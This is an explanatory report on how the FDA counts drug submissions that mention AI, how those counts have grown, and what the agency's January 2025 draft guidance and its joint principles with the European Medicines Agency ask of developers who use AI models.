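Analysts could learn much more from a list of the milestone payments buyers have made, with the date and drug for each, than from a larger headline total. Payments for starting Phase III or winning approval would be especially informative, because a buyer that makes one has usually seen trial results and decided to spend more.

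## What the FDA's count of AI submissions measures

The FDA's count of AI-related submissions is the number of filings from drug developers that mention AI, whether or not AI helped discover the drug. It does not include the trial results that a milestone payment reflects, although FDA staff see those results.

The figure of more than 1,500 submissions has no known source, and it is unclear what period or which parts of the agency it covers. The latest count known to come from an FDA official is lower. Anindita Saha, who works on digital health at the agency, put the total at over 1,000 in June 2026, according to RAPS. Saha's total covers both the drug center, which reviews most medicines, including antibodies, and the biologics center, which reviews products such as vaccines and gene therapies.

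### How the FDA counts

In a 2022 paper, FDA scientists described searching the drug center's databases for filings that contained "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", according to IntuitionLabs' *How Many FDA Submissions Use AI?* (2026). The search covered requests to start human trials and applications to sell new drugs, generic copies and biological products. Such a search misses developers who used AI without saying so and includes those who mentioned it only in passing. It is unclear whether the FDA's later counts used the same search.

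Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order from September 2026 (FDA, 2026). If drug developers do the same, a search for the old terms will miss some of their filings.

The search found one submission in 2016 and one in 2017. *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports three in 2018 and 170 in 2022. Pink Sheet's *FDA's CDER Is Fostering Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Drug Development* gives 14 for 2020 and 175 for 2022. The count rose about ninefold in 2021, to 132. Some of that increase may have come from developers writing about AI more often, rather than using it more.

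Since then, FDA officials have mostly announced running totals.

| Announced | Total since 2016 | Centers covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 300 | Drug | FDA |
| January 2025 | Over 500, up to the end of 2023 | Drug | IntuitionLabs |
| October 2025 | Over 1,000 | Drug | RAPS (2025) |
| June 2026 | Over 1,000 | Drug and biologics | RAPS |
| By November 2026 | Over 1,500 | Unknown | Unknown |

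The totals can be well out of date when officials announce them. The known yearly counts through 2022 add up to 321, so the "over 300" announced in May 2024 probably included submissions only through 2022.

The drug center's totals through 2023 and through October 2025 start in the same year. If staff also used the same search for both, the center received about as many AI submissions in the 22 months after 2023 (roughly 280 a year) as in the previous eight years.

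The 1,500 can't be compared directly with the earlier 500 because nobody knows whether the two counts cover the same filings. At 280 filings a year, the drug center's total would have reached only about 1,300 by November 2026. If the 1,500 is accurate, then filings sped up, the count included the biologics center, or it used a broader definition.

Adding the two centers' counts together might explain it. IntuitionLabs reports that in January 2025 the FDA gave a separate figure of over 560 for the biologics center, which makes 1,560 with the drug center's 1,000. But Saha's "over 1,000" for both centers would then greatly understate the total, so the 560 may already have included the drug center's submissions.

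### What the filings use AI for

The FDA's breakdown by type of filing covers 2016 to 2021, and nearly all the growth in submissions in those years came from drugs still in testing. Of the 132 submissions in 2021, 128 were requests to begin or continue human trials. Only two were applications to sell a drug, according to IntuitionLabs, and the other two submissions are unexplained. Clinical research accounted for 118 of the 132, or 89%.

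Cancer was the largest disease area in 2021, with 27% of submissions, followed by psychiatry with 15% and gastroenterology with 12%. Saha said in 2026 that cancer now accounts for most submissions.

No published count shows how many filings use AI for each purpose, but FDA officials have described the range of uses. Slides by Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy at the agency's drug center, cover uses from choosing a target to watching for side effects after a drug goes on sale. Before human trials, a developer might use a model to predict how the body will absorb a drug or whether the drug will be toxic. During trials, developers use AI to choose doses, recruit suitable patients, pick hospitals and assess endpoints, for instance by measuring tumors on scans. Some also create "digital twins", according to RAPS. Researchers can use these simulated patients to estimate how a participant would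 have fared without the drug.

These uses differ greatly in importance, but each submission counts once, whether the developer used machine learning to pick hospitals or relied on a model for its evidence of benefit. Many of the filings may describe small experiments. IntuitionLabs reports that in a 2024 survey of 302 organizations by Tufts University's drug development center, an average of only 10.7% had fully implemented AI across clinical development activities.

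### Three similar numbers

**AI-discovered drugs.** Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 AI-enabled drugs. At one submission each, these would have made up less than 12% of the drug center's total at the time of over 1,000 AI submissions. The search also covers applications for generics, which copy existing drugs and so cannot be new AI-discovered molecules. One drug may appear more than once, because its developer files a request to start trials and later an application for approval.

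**AI-enabled medical devices.** The FDA keeps a public list of devices that use AI, such as software that reads X-rays. It had 1,524 entries in March 2026 (IntuitionLabs) and about 1,600 by September (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Every entry is a product that the FDA has authorized for sale, whereas a drug submission may concern a drug that later fails. The "more than 1,500" figure may have been taken from this list by mistake, since it closely matches the March total, but there is no direct evidence of this.

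The FDA's drug center receives roughly 1,500 initial requests a year to start human trials, for drugs of every kind. The 170 AI submissions in 2022 equal about 11% of that total, but this is only a rough guide to AI's share because the 170 include other types of filing.

The FDA's own use of AI is also separate from its count of AI submissions. In 2025 the agency gave its staff a language model called Elsa to help summarize documents and review trial plans. The number of internal AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). That increase doesn't measure how often drug developers use AI.

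### The January 2025 draft guidance

The growth in submissions led the FDA to publish a draft of its first guidance on AI in drug development in January 2025. Guidance is advice on how developers can meet the agency's requirements. The draft applies when a developer uses AI to produce information meant to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. It excludes drug discovery and AI that only makes a company more efficient, such as software that helps staff write a filing.

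The FDA asks developers to show that a model is credible for a stated "context of use", the specific job it will do, as Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported. A model that reliably measures tumors on scans may be useless for predicting side effects, so evidence for one job does not carry over to another. The method has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the answer.
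3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do.
4. Plan how to test whether the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

One of the FDA's two examples is a model that sorts trial patients by their risk of a dangerous reaction, to decide who needs 24 hours of hospital monitoring. The details and numbers below are invented to show how the steps might work.

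The developer's question is which patients can safely go home after a dose (step 1). The model will score each patient from blood tests and medical history, and those with low scores will go home without further checks (step 2). The decision depends only on the model's score, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high (step 3). If a doctor also reviewed every patient, the model would have less influence and the risk would be lower.

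Because the risk is high, the developer plans a demanding test on the records of 1,000 past patients who were not in the training data. To pass, the model must identify a low-risk group whose reaction rate has a 95% confidence interval entirely below 1% (step 4). The model labels 600 patients low-risk, three of whom had the reaction, a rate of 0.5% (step 5). The developer reports this rate with its interval, 0.2% to 1.5%, and discloses that it left out some patients with missing blood tests (step 6).

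The model fails because 1.5% is above the limit (step 7). The developer could test it on more patients. If the reaction rate stayed at 0.5%, the developer would need a little over 1,500 low-risk patients to bring the top of the interval below 1%. The developer could also add a doctor's review, keep low-risk patients in the hospital for a few hours, improve the model, or give up on using the model for this purpose.

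Hussein Ezzeldin, a policy adviser at the drug center, warned in June 2026 that AI models are good at finding patterns but "not good at finding rare events", RAPS reports. Dangerous drug reactions are often rare, so a developer may have few cases to train or test a model like this one.

The FDA's other example is a model that uses images to check whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount could harm patients. But if the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch by another method, the model has less influence, and the developer could justify testing it less rigorously.

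### Whether the guidance is final

The guidance was still a draft on August 1, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, and no later final version is known. A draft is not yet meant for use, and even a final version would not bind developers or the FDA, but developers can use the seven steps to prepare for reviewers' questions.

Drug companies have asked for more detail, and Saha said the FDA had heard "loud and clear" that they want practical examples. BIO, the biotechnology trade association, asked how the method should work when an outside vendor builds and maintains the model, since the drug developer may not know exactly how the vendor trained it. An existing FDA program, ISTAND, may help in some cases. It lets the maker of a tool ask the agency to accept it for use in many drug programs, so that each developer does not have to justify it again. By July 2025 the program had taken on eight proposals,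 three of them for AI tools.

Changes in the FDA's leadership may delay the final version. The commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had left by July 2026. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority, but Fakhouri told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. The drug center is still planning new guidance, and in July it added advice on checking AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical research to its list for the year (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

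### The ten principles issued with Europe

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, published ten principles for using AI in drug development:

1. Design AI around people's needs and values.
2. Match the safeguards to the risk.
3. Follow the relevant legal, technical and scientific standards.
4. Define the context of use clearly.
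5. Involve experts from all the relevant fields.
6. Document where data come from and how staff process them.
7. Follow good practice in designing and building models.
8. Test performance in a way that suits the risk.
9. Manage a model throughout its life, including after its data change.
10. Give users and patients clear, essential information.

The principles overlap heavily with the draft guidance, particularly on risk and context of use, but they are much more general and do not specify how accurate a model has to be. They are useful mainly because a company seeking approval in both the United States and Europe can plan around one set of expectations. Under the ninth principle, the developer also has to keep checking a model after it passes an initial test, because a model that predicts reactions well in one hospital may do worse when the hospital changes its blood tests.

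### Why developers need not report that AI designed a molecule

The draft guidance does not cover drug discovery, so it does not call for developers to disclose whether AI designed their molecules. No FDA rule requiring this disclosure has turned up, but one may exist.

The exclusion makes sense given what the FDA has to decide. Reviewers need to know what a molecule is, how the company makes it and what it does in animals and people. They can judge this from the same tests whether a chemist or a computer proposed the structure. A chemist can use a safety prediction to choose a molecule, and the developer can leave that prediction out of the filing because it still has to test the molecule. The guidance would apply if the developer submitted the prediction as evidence of safety.

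Many companies mention AI because it attracts investors and partners, and the FDA's search will find any mention in a filing. A company that designed its molecule with AI but didn't say so in a filing would not appear in the count, even if its drug later won approval.

Outsiders can't sort the submissions because much of the information in them is confidential. In June 2026, Saha said the FDA could not share everything about the 1,000 submissions but was working out how best to release some of the information. The agency already publishes examples, going back to 2011, of how real-world evidence contributed to its decisions on individual products. A similar list for AI would show which filings relied on a model to support a claim about a drug, and whether reviewers accepted it.
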